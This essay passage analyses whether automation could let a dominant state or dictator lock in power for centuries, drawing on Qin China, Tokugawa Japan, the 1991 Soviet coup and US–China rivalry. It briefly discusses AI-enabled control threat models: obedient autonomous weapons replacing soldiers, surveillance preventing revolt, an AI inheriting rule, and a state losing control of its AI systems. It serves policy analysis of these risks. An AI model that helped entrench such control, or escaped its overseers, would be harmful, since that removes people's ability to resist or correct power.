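Sima Qian wrote a century later, under the dynasty that had replaced Qin, so his details may be unfair, but there is no doubt that Qin collapsed quickly. Although no rival state remained, Qin had a disputed succession, a divided court and an army of resentful conscripts. The unified state survived under the Han emperors, who kept much of Qin's administration, eased its punishments and ruled for most of the next four centuries.

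The Tokugawa family ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. It destroyed its last serious domestic rival in 1615, and by 1639 had expelled all European traders except the Dutch, whom it soon confined to an island at Nagasaki. About 260 lords kept their own lands and soldiers, but they had to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. These requirements used up money they might have spent on war. Branches of the family could supply an heir when the main line failed, and 15 shoguns succeeded one another without a war over the succession.

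This system kept Japan at peace for more than two centuries, but Japan fell behind militarily. The government had banned large ships in the 1630s and had nothing to match the American steam warships that arrived in 1853. The concessions it then made to foreigners discredited it at home. Two southwestern domains, Satsuma and Choshu, had kept their own armies. They bought modern rifles from Western dealers and overthrew the government.

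Tokugawa Japan is good evidence that a regime can last a long time when its subjects cannot look to foreign models or flee abroad. It is weaker evidence about a world with no rivals, because other countries kept developing new technology while Japan was closed, and American steamships eventually helped force it open. A state that dominated the whole planet would face no comparable threat unless a group within its borders developed superior technology.

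Layne recalls that he and Waltz predicted a quick end to American predominance after 1991, but it lasted. At market exchange rates, the United States produced about 26 percent of world output in 1991, on World Bank figures, and 26.0 percent in 2025. But American output was about 16 times China's in 1991 and only 1.6 times in 2025. China grew by buying, copying and improving foreign technology, in a trading system that the United States had largely built. Wohlforth expected that no state would match the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for many decades. China's economy passed America's at purchasing power parity 18 years after that prediction.

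Analysts disagree about whether the United States is still the only great power. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2023) argues that it is less dominant than it was but still safely ahead of China. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that American officials do not act as if this were so, since they doubt that they can meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and they court India and Japan as partners against China. Either way, the American lead shrank because China grew faster, without a military defeat or a change to the US constitution. A leader in automation would try to prevent a rival from catching up in this way by withholding its technology.

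### Which causes of collapse automation would remove

A regime survives only if it avoids every cause of collapse. If its chance of falling is *h* each year, its chance of lasting *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T*.

A regime with a 2 percent yearly risk of collapse has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. Suppose foreign rivals account for a quarter of that risk, revolts and mutinies for another quarter, and splits among the rulers for half. If automation and the disappearance of rivals removed every risk except the splits, the yearly risk would fall to 1 percent. The chance of lasting a century would rise to 37 percent, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be about 1 in 23,000. An even chance of lasting that long would require a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent. Lock-in therefore requires removing nearly every cause of collapse, including those that involve only a few people.

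| Cause of collapse | Example | Under full automation with no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign pressure | Japan, 1853–68 | Removed, unless other states regain strength |
| Revolt by subjects | Qin conscripts, 209 BCE | Much weaker |
| Troops who refuse orders | Moscow, 1991 | Removed, if the machines obey |
| Split among the rulers | Li Si and Zhao Gao | Remains, among fewer people |
| Succession | Qin, 210 BCE | Remains, unless an AI takes over |
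| Failure or disobedience of AI systems | None so far | New |

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, and elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. With autonomous weapons, a regime would not depend on soldiers who might refuse orders, and surveillance would make it hard to organise a revolt like the one that began the fall of the Qin dynasty.

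Splits among the rulers are harder to remove. If ten people jointly command the machines, there are fewer potential traitors than in an army of a million, but anyone who gained sole command could dispose of the other nine. Each would know this and so have a reason to act first. Forethought sees a similar problem inside companies, where a chief executive could outwit the board or start ignoring it once AGI existed. Requiring several people to approve every important order would help, as long as none of them could get around the requirement.

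Rulers have often tried to avoid the succession problem by prolonging their own lives. 80,000 Hours recounts that Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans, and that Kazakhstan's longevity research under Nursultan Nazarbayev reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Handing power to an AI would work better in principle, but the dictator's colleagues and children would have to accept a ruler they could never overrule, so they would have strong reason to sabotage the plan while the dictator was still alive.

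Machines would also create a danger that no earlier regime has faced. A million copies of one AI system might all make the same mistake on the same day, which a million soldiers rarely do. If a dominant state lost control of its systems, no other state would be strong enough to contain them.

### One dominant state, two blocs or a federation

A single dominant state would probably keep its rank longest if it could stop its technology from spreading. It would face little risk of a war between great powers, and the main threats to its regime would be internal splits and succession. If it governed badly, its people would have nowhere else to go.

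If two rival blocs remained, each bloc's citizens would have another system to compare with their own and a possible refuge, as citizens of East and West did during the Cold War. The risk of a great-power war would also remain. If larger economies grow faster, the balance between the blocs might not last unless technology spread easily between them.

But rival regimes do not always shelter each other's dissidents. In 1849, Tsar Nicholas I sent nearly 200,000 Russian troops to help Austria crush a revolution in Hungary, partly because he feared it would spread to Poland. Two automated dictatorships could likewise agree to return each other's fugitives. A second bloc protects people only if the two regimes differ and at least one accepts refugees.

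A federation would allow some rivalry within a common set of rules. Its citizens could compare the member states and move between them. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970, many to escape segregation, and in the North they could vote. But the southern states kept segregation until the 1960s, so being able to move north helped the migrants long before it changed the South.

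Internal checks work only if members hold something the centre cannot easily take away, as the Tokugawa lords did with their own armies. In an automated federation, the equivalent would be machines that each member controls, or a real share of control over the common AI. Such checks let members resist an oppressive centre, but also let them fight one another, as the American states did from 1861 to 1865. A federation with strong checks is therefore likely to be less durable than a single dominant state, which may be a reason to prefer the federation.

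### Lasting and good

How long a distribution of power lasts is a separate question from whether it is good. Tokugawa rule gave Japan a long peace, but also a hereditary order in which most people could not change their social position. The fall of Qin ended a harsh government and started years of civil war. Finnveden and colleagues' argument applies to any rules, so an institution could lock in fair elections as easily as a dictator's wishes.

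Even well-meaning founders may lock in their mistakes. The American constitution, written in 1787, protected three of its provisions from amendment. One prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Congress's ban took effect on the first day that the constitution allowed. Another guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees to give it up, and its protection has no end date. California and Wyoming each elect two senators, although California now has nearly 70 times as many people.
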